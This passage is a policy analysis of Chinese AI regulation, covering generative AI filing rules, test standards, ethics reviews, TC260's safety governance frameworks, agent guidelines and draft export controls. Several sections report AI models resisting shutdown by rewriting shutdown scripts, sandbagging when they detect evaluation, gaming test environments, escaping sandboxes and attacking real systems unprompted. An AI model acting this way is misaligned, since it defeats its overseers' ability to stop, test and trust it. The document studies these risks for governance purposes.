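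That is quick, but the standard was binding only because a legal duty already existed. Tests for dangerous capabilities could become binding the same way, since the filing procedure is already in place, and Sheehan expects the CAC to "bolt" cyber tests onto it. Officials would have to create a new duty before they could enforce a standard on misalignment during training, because a company files only when it wants to offer a service to the public.

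China also regulates some AI issues faster than others. Standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of TC260 issuing its first framework in September 2024. The same framework included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, but two years later China had not imposed any binding duty tied to a model's capability.

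CNA reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Tse said would be the first in the world. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. The industry pledges of 2019 and 2020 took two or three years to become regulations, so a slow start doesn't prove that officials have lost interest.

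Requirements can soften before they become binding, as they did with the generative AI rules in 2023. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that this also happened with the 2026 rules on AI companions. The final text strengthened the protection of children but dropped requirements that the industry would have found hard to implement at scale. Some guidance may never become law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and was keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework. Even a law on misalignment in 2027 or 2028 would not make company plans redundant in 2026.

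### Where the views part

The three views disagree on four points, and evidence can bear on each of them:

- The first is what binds. SemiAnalysis says that no legal duty depends on a model's capability, while Singer and Concordia AI put more weight on where guidance and pledges are heading.
- Another is which risks officials recognise. Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI and loss of control in July 2026, but DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, found it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about misalignment as safety researchers understand it.
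- The views also differ over who can test and enforce. Officials can replace a company's judgement only if they have the access, skill and authority to examine a model themselves. China's official counterpart to the British institute is, in the words of Elmgren and colleagues, "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".
- Finally, there is what the companies do. If the state has taken over the work, developers should leave dangerous capabilities to officials or report on them privately. On the gap view, their efforts should be patchy and depend on each company's own choices, and on the complement view they should grow as official guidance does.

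## What the binding rules require before and after a model is released

Reading the rules can settle much of the disagreement over what binds Chinese developers. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies jointly issued in 2023.

### Which services the rules cover

Under Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. After receiving comments on its draft, the CAC added an exemption for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. According to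 *平衡与发展* (2023), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, this change greatly lightened the compliance burden during model development and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI internally. The exemption also covers training and internal use, the stages at which a developer has the best chance of catching misalignment.

Article 17 of the final text requires an official security assessment only for public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice this includes general chatbots such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The draft would have required an assessment for all public services (Library of Congress, 2023).

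Article 2 applies based on who can use a service, and Article 17 applies based on whether the service could sway or organise people. Neither depends on how good the model is at biology or hacking. On this wording, a weak chatbot that anyone can use needs an assessment, while a much stronger model that designs proteins for specialists might not.

### How filing works

Filing consists of two procedures, and the Guangzhou city government explains both in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The older one, algorithm filing, comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A provider confirms its identity on a CAC website, describes its algorithm, submits its own safety assessment and writes a public summary of how the algorithm works. It must do this within ten working days after the service starts, so algorithm filing alone can't delay a launch.

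The second procedure, model filing, can. It has five main steps:

1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and receives a form.
2. It assesses the model and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model, then submits again.
4. The provincial office sends a successful application to the CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and carries out another technical review.
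5. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. A company that fails the CAC's review has to file again.

The documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the instructions for workers who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with moderation filters on and one with them off. The unfiltered account may be important because an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would also want the filters off. However, the model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who only asks it to demonstrate a capability might miss one that it has.

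The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator. If it does its own, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), the first final version of the test requirements, says three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the assessment's legal part. A company could admit that it had not met a requirement, explain why and describe its plan to comply, and the report would then conclude that the service met the requirements in part.

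A company that builds a public service on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration and does not submit a safety assessment report. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and another 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the CAC announced another 48 filings for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April.

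### What the tests measure

The national standard that grew out of TC260's requirements, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but companies have to submit keyword lists and test questions when they file, according to AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among its drafting organisations, and Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud were among those of the 2024 version. Their involvement weakens the claim that Chinese developers don't see safety rules as their concern, though helping officials draft a standard is safer for a company than publishing its own.

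*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing other people's trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine or critical infrastructure.

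The standard gives these minimum numbers for the main tests:

| What the company tests | Questions it must have | Sample it must check | Result it must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by automated tools | At least 90% free of them |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
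| Whether training data is free of illegal and harmful content | Not applicable | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by automated tools | 96% by hand and 98% by tools |

The standard specifies the subjects of the test questions, and each company writes the questions itself. For the first test, a company might ask its model to write a leaflet urging a province to secede, a job advertisement that excludes people from one region or an article revealing a private person's medical history. The questions that the model should not refuse have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. For these, the company might ask how the National People's Congress works or what a particular revolutionary did.

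Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, "core values" and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These quotas come to 1,130 questions, of which 850, or three quarters, concern the first two groups. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions in the bank, as long as they concern the listed risks. The questions that the model should refuse can all come from the first two groups.

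The pass rates would also be a poor way to control dangerous capabilities. A model can pass the main test even if 100 of its 1,000 sampled answers contain one of the risks. That may be tolerable for biased or defamatory answers, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be disastrous. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities look for the most harmful thing a model can do with skilled prompting and several attempts, whereas the Chinese tests measure how often its ordinary answers are acceptable. To control these capabilities, officials would have to change how they score answers as well as add weapons questions to the bank.

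### Weapons, hacking, deception and self-replication

None of the 31 risks is about a model helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer, deceiving its overseers, or copying itself. Some weapons questions could fit under broader headings. A recipe for anthrax might count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or harming other people's health, and the first group of risks also includes any other content the law prohibits. A careful company could use these headings to test for weapons instructions, and an official could insist on it, but a company can meet every quota without asking any such questions.

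Other parts of the standard are less relevant to frontier safety than they sound. For example, providers must watch for "injection attacks" and check the model for backdoors, but these provisions cover attacks on the model, not attacks by it. Similarly, a test for false statements is not a test for deception, because a model could give false information without intending to mislead anyone.

The 2024 version did mention these dangers. Providers were to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter four, and the mandatory assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so companies did not have to test for these risks, reach a set score or report results.

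TC260 dropped the passage when it turned the document into a draft national standard, and AI Safety in China notes that the final version did not restore it. The change removed no tests, because the document had never included any for these dangers. But the passage had named the right dangers, companies had to use the document for filing, and TC260 could have added tests in a later version. Instead, it put these dangers in its voluntary governance framework.

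### After launch, and the penalties

The 2025 standard requires the provider to assess the service again after an important update to the model, but the provider organises this assessment itself. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing or distributing it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. If the provider finds a user using the service for something illegal, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report that too.

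Article 14 covers some misuse of dangerous capabilities. For example, a provider must act if it discovers that someone is illegally using its public chatbot to write ransomware. But this duty begins only when the provider discovers the misuse, and by then the user may have already launched the attack. The article also doesn't cover a model that misbehaves on its own while its user is doing legal work.

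Article 19 gives officials broad inspection powers. Providers must explain the sources and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors any technical or other help they need. Officials could probably use these powers to request test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Article 19 does not require providers to supply them unless asked. These duties also do not apply to a developer whose model is still exempt under Article 2, because it is not yet a provider.

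The penalties in Article 21 come mostly from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where these laws set no penalty for a violation, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. The police can also impose administrative penalties, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. A company can also lose access to the market over missing paperwork, without a formal penalty. Han Kun reports that an app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 because they lacked the required licences.

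Suspension is a heavy penalty for a chatbot company, probably heavier than anything an American developer faces for breaking its own safety plan. But it applies only when a provider breaks the rules. A provider could meet all its duties under the Interim Measures and still launch a chatbot with dangerous hacking skills, because the Measures set no limit on those skills.

### The other binding rules

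Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Providers have to add a visible or audible label and put hidden information in the file, including the provider's name or code. Han Kun's survey of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), explains that the rules also cover the platforms that distribute the content. Labels help people recognise a deepfake and may help investigators trace it, but they do nothing about malicious code that a criminal does not share.

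The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. Under it, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on how the government will promote cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers. In practice, the law matters to developers mainly because it supplies some of the penalties in the Interim Measures.

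The rules on ethics review are more relevant to frontier models, because they apply before a company offers anything to the public. The industry ministry and nine other government bodies published them on a trial basis in early April 2026. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI research and development must set up ethics committees and have them review projects before they go ahead. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists "controllability and trustworthiness" among the subjects of the review, which is the closest any of these rules comes to addressing misalignment.

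Three kinds of project also need a review by outside experts. According to 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, these are systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. The experts have 30 days to reply. The committee then considers their opinion and makes the final decision, after which it normally has to check on the project at least every six months.

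These reviews could become the legal basis for examining frontier models during development, but there are several obstacles. The company's own committee, or a service centre it hires, conducts the first review. A chatbot developer can skip the outside review if it has already filed under the other AI rules and the filing included an ethics review. None of the three categories mentions weapons or hacking. The system is also very new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began piloting it in selected provinces in May.

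The rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). They apply to AI companions, for example, but exempt ordinary customer service bots and work assistants. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors and must respond when a user threatens suicide. They also need separate consent to train models on users' conversations with these services, according to Han Kun (2026).

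A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches such a service, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), an American law firm, and Han Kun. Officials are therefore willing to write numerical thresholds into binding rules. These thresholds measure how many people a service could harm emotionally. Similar thresholds for dangerous capabilities would be harder to set, since a single user with a powerful enough model might do enormous damage.

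### Where a general AI law stands

China has no general AI law that could fill these gaps. The 2023 and 2024 legislative plans of the State Council, China's cabinet, included submitting a draft AI law to the national legislature. The 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work" for the healthy development of AI. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the unofficial drafts, argued that the government was changing its approach rather than giving up. She expected it to amend existing laws and pass small, targeted regulations before attempting a comprehensive law.

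Three groups of legal scholars have written model laws. The latest, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is a 13-page statement of principles, less than half as long as the other two. Concordia AI reports that it would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security or involve terrorism, and would treat some systems as high-risk because of their capabilities. These include large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making and social mobilisation, so even these reformers were thinking more about influence over society than about help with weapons.

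The same month, state media published two articles opposing a unified law, one arguing that the conditions were not ripe. In August 2026 the foreign ministry official spoke of speeding up research into AI legislation, which suggests renewed interest, but research is an early stage of lawmaking.

### One model at five stages

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a frontier model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. During training, the model sometimes altered the tests its code was supposed to pass. The developer first uses the model internally as a research agent, then sells it to a few companies, releases it as a public chatbot in China, and publishes the weights.

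The Interim Measures do not apply during training, because the public can't yet use the model. But a developer that expects to launch a chatbot will follow some of them from the start, since mistakes in handling data are hard to correct once the model has been trained. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The 2025 standard also bars providers from using a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. A companion standard on training data took effect on the same day, and another on data labelling requires safety training on at least 200 examples for each of the 31 risks.

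The ethics committee must review the project, and might treat the model's cheating as a question of controllability if the engineers mentioned it. But none of these rules requires the developer to look for cheating, test the model's hacking skills or stop training if either becomes alarming. The developer has general legal duties to protect its networks and data, but the AI rules don't require stronger protection for the weights of a more dangerous model.

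When the developer starts using the model as a research agent, Article 2 still exempts it. The agent may be able to read the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor without anyone having to file anything. The company might need an outside ethics review if officials considered the agent a highly autonomous decision system for a setting with safety risks, but it is unclear whether they would classify a software research tool that way. If the agent attacked another company's computers, ordinary cybersecurity and criminal law would apply, and the developer might have to report a serious incident. These laws deal with the damage after it happens, whereas an American company's safety plan would ideally have set conditions for the agent's access beforehand.

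The rules are least clear when a developer sells a model only to businesses. Under Article 22, a company offering generative AI through an API can be a provider, but Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public, and the text doesn't specify whether a handful of corporate customers count as the public. If a bank buys the model only for its own staff, the developer has a good argument that it doesn't need to file. If the bank puts the model into a public app, the app is clearly covered. The bank could use the lighter registration procedure only if the underlying model had already been filed, so the developer has a commercial reason to file even if the law doesn't require it. The duty doesn't depend in either case on whether the model can break into the bank's computers.

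Almost all the rules apply to the public chatbot. The developer has to complete both kinds of filing, run the standard's tests, label images and other generated content, accept complaints and deal with illegal use. If it adds a virtual companion, the rules on human-like services apply as well. Officials can refuse to give the model a filing number, and they can test it without its filters, which gives them a real chance to discover its hacking skills. But they are not required to look for those skills, and the model could pass every test in the standard without anyone asking it to exploit a software flaw. The cheating would be even harder to find, because the model cheated while completing tasks, and the test questions cover its answers.

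Publishing the weights probably requires no filing, because uploading a file of parameters doesn't produce text or images for the public and so doesn't seem to be a generative AI service under Article 2. A 2025 article in *Science*, whose co-authors include Zhang Linghan and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, supports this reading. According to AI Safety in China, the article describes Chinese regulation as exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. Anyone who then runs the model as a public chatbot in China has to file, but a criminal running it on his own computer does not. The developer could therefore release the weights before its chatbot had passed the CAC's review, or without ever offering a chatbot. The draft export controls could restrict a model with strong hacking skills, but only if the ministries treat a public download as an export.

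The standard's section on models that run on users' devices requires activation through official channels, a module that checks answers against a keyword list, and security updates when the device goes online. A phone manufacturer could comply, but the developer can't make someone who has downloaded the weights keep the module or install the updates.

The *Science* article acknowledges that misuse of open-source models could pose "extreme risks." It recommends more caution with frontier models and better evidence from Chinese developers of their safety measures. In a separate essay from May 2025, Zhang and a colleague, He Jiaxin, proposed that non-profit open-source developers could be excused from some duties, such as algorithm filing, if they met strict conditions, including publishing model cards and risk assessments, putting safeguards in place and fixing flaws that users reported. They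 reasoned that public disclosure would already provide the transparency that filing is meant to achieve. Their proposal is nearly the reverse of the redundancy claim, because a company's own publications would make part of the state's oversight unnecessary.

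## What official documents say about dangerous capabilities and loss of control

TC260 no longer mentions weapons or self-copying AI in the document that companies use for filing, but its AI Safety Governance Framework discusses both at length. TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. Other official bodies have issued documents on agents, emergencies and exports that deal with some of the same dangers. Some of the passages on these dangers are surprisingly specific, but very few require developers to do anything.

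### Three versions of the framework

TC260 published the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on 9 September 2024. It had a diplomatic purpose as well as a technical one, since TC260 wrote it to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 sorted the risks into three groups, which it has kept ever since. Inherent risks, such as bias in training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfake fraud, come from how people use it. Derivative risks, such as job losses, are its indirect effects on society.

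Loss of control was one of the derivative risks. According to Geopolitechs, the same group included data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity from relying too much on AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports TC260 as saying it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This gave developers very little guidance, because the passage was about AI that did not exist yet. Self-awareness is also hard to test for, and loss of control doesn't require it, since a model could resist being shut down without being aware of anything.

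In version 2.0, from September 2025, the scenario began with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. TC260 also added a principle on preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

This time TC260 also suggested countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. They also mention a new appendix, whose first item was that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Geopolitechs adds that developers should be able to return a model to an earlier version. These precautions are sensible, but most of them are emergency measures, which help only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model does not interfere with them.

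Version 2.0 also went further on dangerous capabilities. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that developers inevitably train modern models on knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive data from these fields out of their training sets.

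Filtering the training data would probably help, but TC260's own warning mentioned a way around it, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model that was not trained on a paper about pathogens could still find one and explain it to the user. The developer would have to test the finished model to learn whether the filtering had worked.

Open-weight models were another new subject. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, and that one model's flaws could spread to anything built on it. It recommended that developers and others assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly, but this does nothing to stop criminals, who can skip the assessment. Sheehan and Singer found the recommendation unsatisfying.

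TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the contributors included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the CAC's technical centres, research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, gives the total as 26 organisations. The text therefore shows what many Chinese specialists could agree on with the regulator's approval, which is not necessarily what the Party leadership thinks.

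### Models that deceive and disobey

The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is that it now treats misbehaviour as a fault of existing models, listing it with hallucination among the inherent risks. According to the framework, a model trying to complete a task or reach a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse its user's instructions.

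TC260 supports the entry with three kinds of incident, which it takes from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down. They rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better verdict. This makes sense for a model if a high score on a hacking test would lead its developer to restrict it.
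- Some tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, and ended up breaking into real systems outside it. TC260 names no company, but this closely matches the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make it harder for people to control or interrupt a model, and harder to trust safety tests. Unreliable tests are a problem for Chinese regulators, because an official who tests a chatbot through an account from its developer may see only how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. The first incident is also a problem for version 2.0, because a model that rewrites its shutdown script has disabled the one-click control.

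This is misalignment in the ordinary sense of the word. TC260 attributes it to developers not aligning the model well enough in training for it to absorb the safety rules, a cause Western researchers would recognise. Some people in the Chinese system have therefore noticed misalignment, so the gap view is wrong if it means that nobody has. It is still right in its stricter form, that no binding rule requires developers to look for misalignment.

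The preface warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. This is a change from version 2.0, which treated the leap in intelligence as hypothetical.

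A company safety plan would set a threshold for acting on this worry. For instance, a developer might promise to tighten security once its models could do most of its research without help. In its preface, TC260 calls only for attention and vigilance. Its opening principles call the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and describe common guidelines on catastrophic risk as something to study. Neither the preface nor the principles specify when a developer should stop.

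### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Version 3.0 also adds a cybersecurity section that treats dangerous capabilities and misalignment separately. It first considers attackers who use AI. Someone with little skill can now describe an attack in plain language and have a model carry it out, or build an autonomous weapon and spread it. TC260 worries that defences based on fixed rules and known samples will fail against attacks that adapt.

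A separate entry covers agents that attack without being told to. TC260 describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, oversteps its limits while pursuing it, forms its own intention to attack, and then breaks into another system. In serious cases, this could cause a large incident without warning.

TC260 says the danger arises when people give agents network access and let them run programs and handle files. Strange reasoning can then lead to real actions if the model's restraints, the sandbox and the live monitoring are each too weak. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and testing, and have broken out of test environments.

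Dangerous capabilities and loss of control call for different safeguards, which matters for whether state regulation can stand in for companies' own policies. A filter that refuses criminals' requests would not stop an agent from causing harm while carrying out a harmless request. TC260 evidently understands the difference, but its test standard for filing covers neither danger.

### Whether a risk grade triggers a duty

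Two of the three annexes to version 3.0 could turn these warnings into procedures. One sets out principles for grading AI risks, and the other is a framework for managing the risks of agents.

The five grades depend on a system's use, intelligence and scale, the same three factors as in version 2.0. OhmyNews adds that each industry is to write its own detailed rules. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, says the new version places more emphasis than earlier ones on matching safety measures to grades.

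No grade triggers a legal duty by itself, because the framework is guidance. Regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That may give it some practical force, particularly with a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot. But a company can't know in advance how strictly an official will apply the framework, or whether the official will look at the passages on deception.

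The grading method also suits finished products much better than frontier models. A model still in training has no application and no users, so two of the three factors barely apply to it. The third factor, intelligence, might reflect the model's hacking skills, but only if somebody had tested them. By contrast, DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks, published in December 2026, sets levels by comparing a model's capabilities with those of the best open-weight models and the global frontier, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

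The annex on agents is more practical. OhmyNews reports that, under the annex, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary compares this to managing personnel from hiring to retirement. China has issued a separate standard on agent identity.

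These controls could limit the damage from a misaligned agent even if nobody had noticed that it was misaligned. For example, an agent that can't open the company's code repository can't tamper with it. The controls would be especially useful inside an AI company, where research agents may otherwise have access to nearly everything. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in an isolated environment. Permissions can fail if the software that enforces them has flaws, and frontier models are becoming good at finding such flaws.

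According to 央广网, Version 3.0 also gives companies the main responsibility, under government supervision, which is a problem for the view that company plans are redundant. The government improves the rules and standards and monitors risks, while companies are to build safety into every step, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. A deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a similar division for testing, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

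On this account, the state expects companies to do most of what a safety plan would involve. It doesn't expect them to publish a plan, so a company could follow the framework in private. But a company that did publish one would hardly be taking over a job the state had reserved for itself.

### More specific steps

Several official documents are narrower than the framework, and a few could have more force.

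| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Risk covered | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Guidance | A wide range, including deceptive models and autonomous cyberattack | Nothing enforceable |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | CAC, the state economic planner and MIIT | Policy document | Operational loss of control, data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, security flaws | Improve its ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, though the guidelines are not law |
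| National standard on agent safety | Still in drafting | Binding once in force | Safety of agents | Nothing yet |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Party Central Committee and State Council | Directs government bodies | AI incidents, among many other emergencies | No duty to test models or write a safety plan |
| Incident-response guide for generative AI services, 2025 | TC260 | Guidance | Security incidents in generative AI services | Nothing enforceable |
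| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology | Draft, binding if adopted | Very large or high-ranking models; strong abilities in malicious code, sandbox escape and self-copying | Register listed exports now; if the draft passes, seek licences and keep prohibited systems in China |

### Agents

A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, describes the agent guidelines as a policy document that sets out principles, minimum safety requirements and a system of graded governance, and that shows the regulators' direction. A developer that ignored them might displease three powerful agencies, but any penalty would have to come from some other law. News reports often make the guidelines sound like binding rules. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, for example, says that they "require" developers to get better at detecting, intervening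 in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

The term "operational loss of control" is broad. If a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox and it deletes everything, the cause could be a simple mistake, a hidden instruction in one of the emails or a misaligned model. Being able to stop the agent and restore the emails helps in each case, so officials can ask for both abilities without first settling the cause. But a developer could meet that request without investigating whether its model tends to misbehave.

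The guidelines also say that users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. This is a reasonable protection against misalignment, but it doesn't protect against dangerous capabilities, because the user may be a criminal.

Guidance like this can still affect what companies do, because lawyers turn it into advice. The second part of the analysis, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, suggests that companies sort their agents into four levels. Agents at the lowest level might only summarise documents, while those at the highest might make payments or change production systems. It recommends testing whether an agent uses unauthorised tools, sends internal data outside the company or gets round its limits when its goal is unclear. It generally advises against putting a high-risk agent into service while it has unsolved problems.

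That amounts to a small safety plan, with levels, tests and a condition for holding back. It is also the process that the complement view describes, in which companies turn official language into decisions. But the firm is advising businesses that use agents, and most of these businesses will never train a frontier model. Its levels depend on what an agent can access and do in a particular company. Alibaba or Moonshot would need different levels to decide whether to release the underlying model.

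The planned standard on agent safety could have much more force than the current test standard for generative AI, because it would be binding in its own right. Its scope will matter at least as much as its legal status. If it covers only agents that companies sell to the public, it will not apply to a developer's own research agents. It could also cover only identities, permissions and logs, which are easier to inspect than a tendency to deceive.

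### Emergencies

The 2025 national emergency plan, on which Zhang and colleagues based their proposal for compulsory company plans, matters mainly because the Party leadership and the cabinet issued it. By listing AI incidents among national emergencies, they gave local officials a reason to prepare for them.

Emergency plans work best when officials can see a danger coming or contain it afterwards, and in an AI incident they may be able to do neither. If a developer has published the weights of a model that can attack power stations, officials can protect the power stations but cannot withdraw the model. If an agent attacks without warning, as TC260 warns could happen, officials may not find out until it has done damage. The useful time to act is before release or during internal testing, when the developer usually has the information needed.

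TC260's incident-response guide is meant for the companies themselves. The law firm writing on Mondaq recommends it as a model for their own procedures. The firm says incidents with agents, such as wrongful payments, damaged production systems and errors that spread from one agent to another, need a different response from traditional cyber incidents. A company that prepared for these would have something like the incident-reporting part of a safety plan, but not the tests or thresholds that are supposed to prevent incidents.

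### Exports

Only the draft export controls would make legal duties depend on what a model can do. The licensing conditions are based on size, training computation and leaderboard rank, which are fairly crude measures of capability. The prohibitions are more precise, and a model would need two of the abilities they list, sandbox escape and self-copying, to evade human control.

Somebody would have to test a model for these abilities to know whether it was prohibited. If the ministries adopt the draft and enforce it properly, Chinese developers that sell abroad might therefore have to run, or submit to, some of the tests in Western safety plans. The CAC could ask to see the results even if nobody published them.

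But if safety is the aim, the draft protects people in the wrong place. A developer could offer a model that easily escapes its sandbox to hundreds of millions of people in China but could not legally sell the same model to a bank in Singapore. This suggests that the ministries are at least partly trying to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals. Officials who can draft a capability limit for exports could also draft one for domestic releases, so its absence from the domestic rules looks more like a choice than a lack of know-how.

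### What leaders and officials have said

Xi Jinping publicly backed these concerns at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Straits Times reports that he asked the authorities to pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Both risk categories come from TC260's framework, and the phrase about human control appears almost word for word in version 3.0, so the leadership and the technical experts are at least using the same language.

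A speech by Xi matters more in China than a similar speech would elsewhere, because officials can cite it when they ask for staff, money or new powers. It should also reassure any developer that was keeping quiet about loss of control until the leadership raised the subject, although TC260 had already raised it in 2024, and had raised weapons by 2025. But Xi's sentence on the subject gives no detail about what a company should test or when it should stop, and almost any policy could be described as following from it.

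Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was much more specific on 1 September. Outlook India reports that Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes, evade safety limits and attack real systems. The warning came after the Hugging Face intrusion in July and after Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British testing sandbox in August, so it applied to Chinese models as well as American ones. The CAC can delay a chatbot's launch, but this was only a warning, and companies can still file without reporting a sandbox escape during testing.

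Other officials have different priorities. In an article that The Straits Times dates to 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, the state security minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives them in order:

1. Hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours and threaten the political system.
2. More powerful cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the examples.
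3. Leaks of secrets, partly because Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Foreign monopolies on AI technology.
5. Disruption of the way officials govern society.
6. Changes in warfare.

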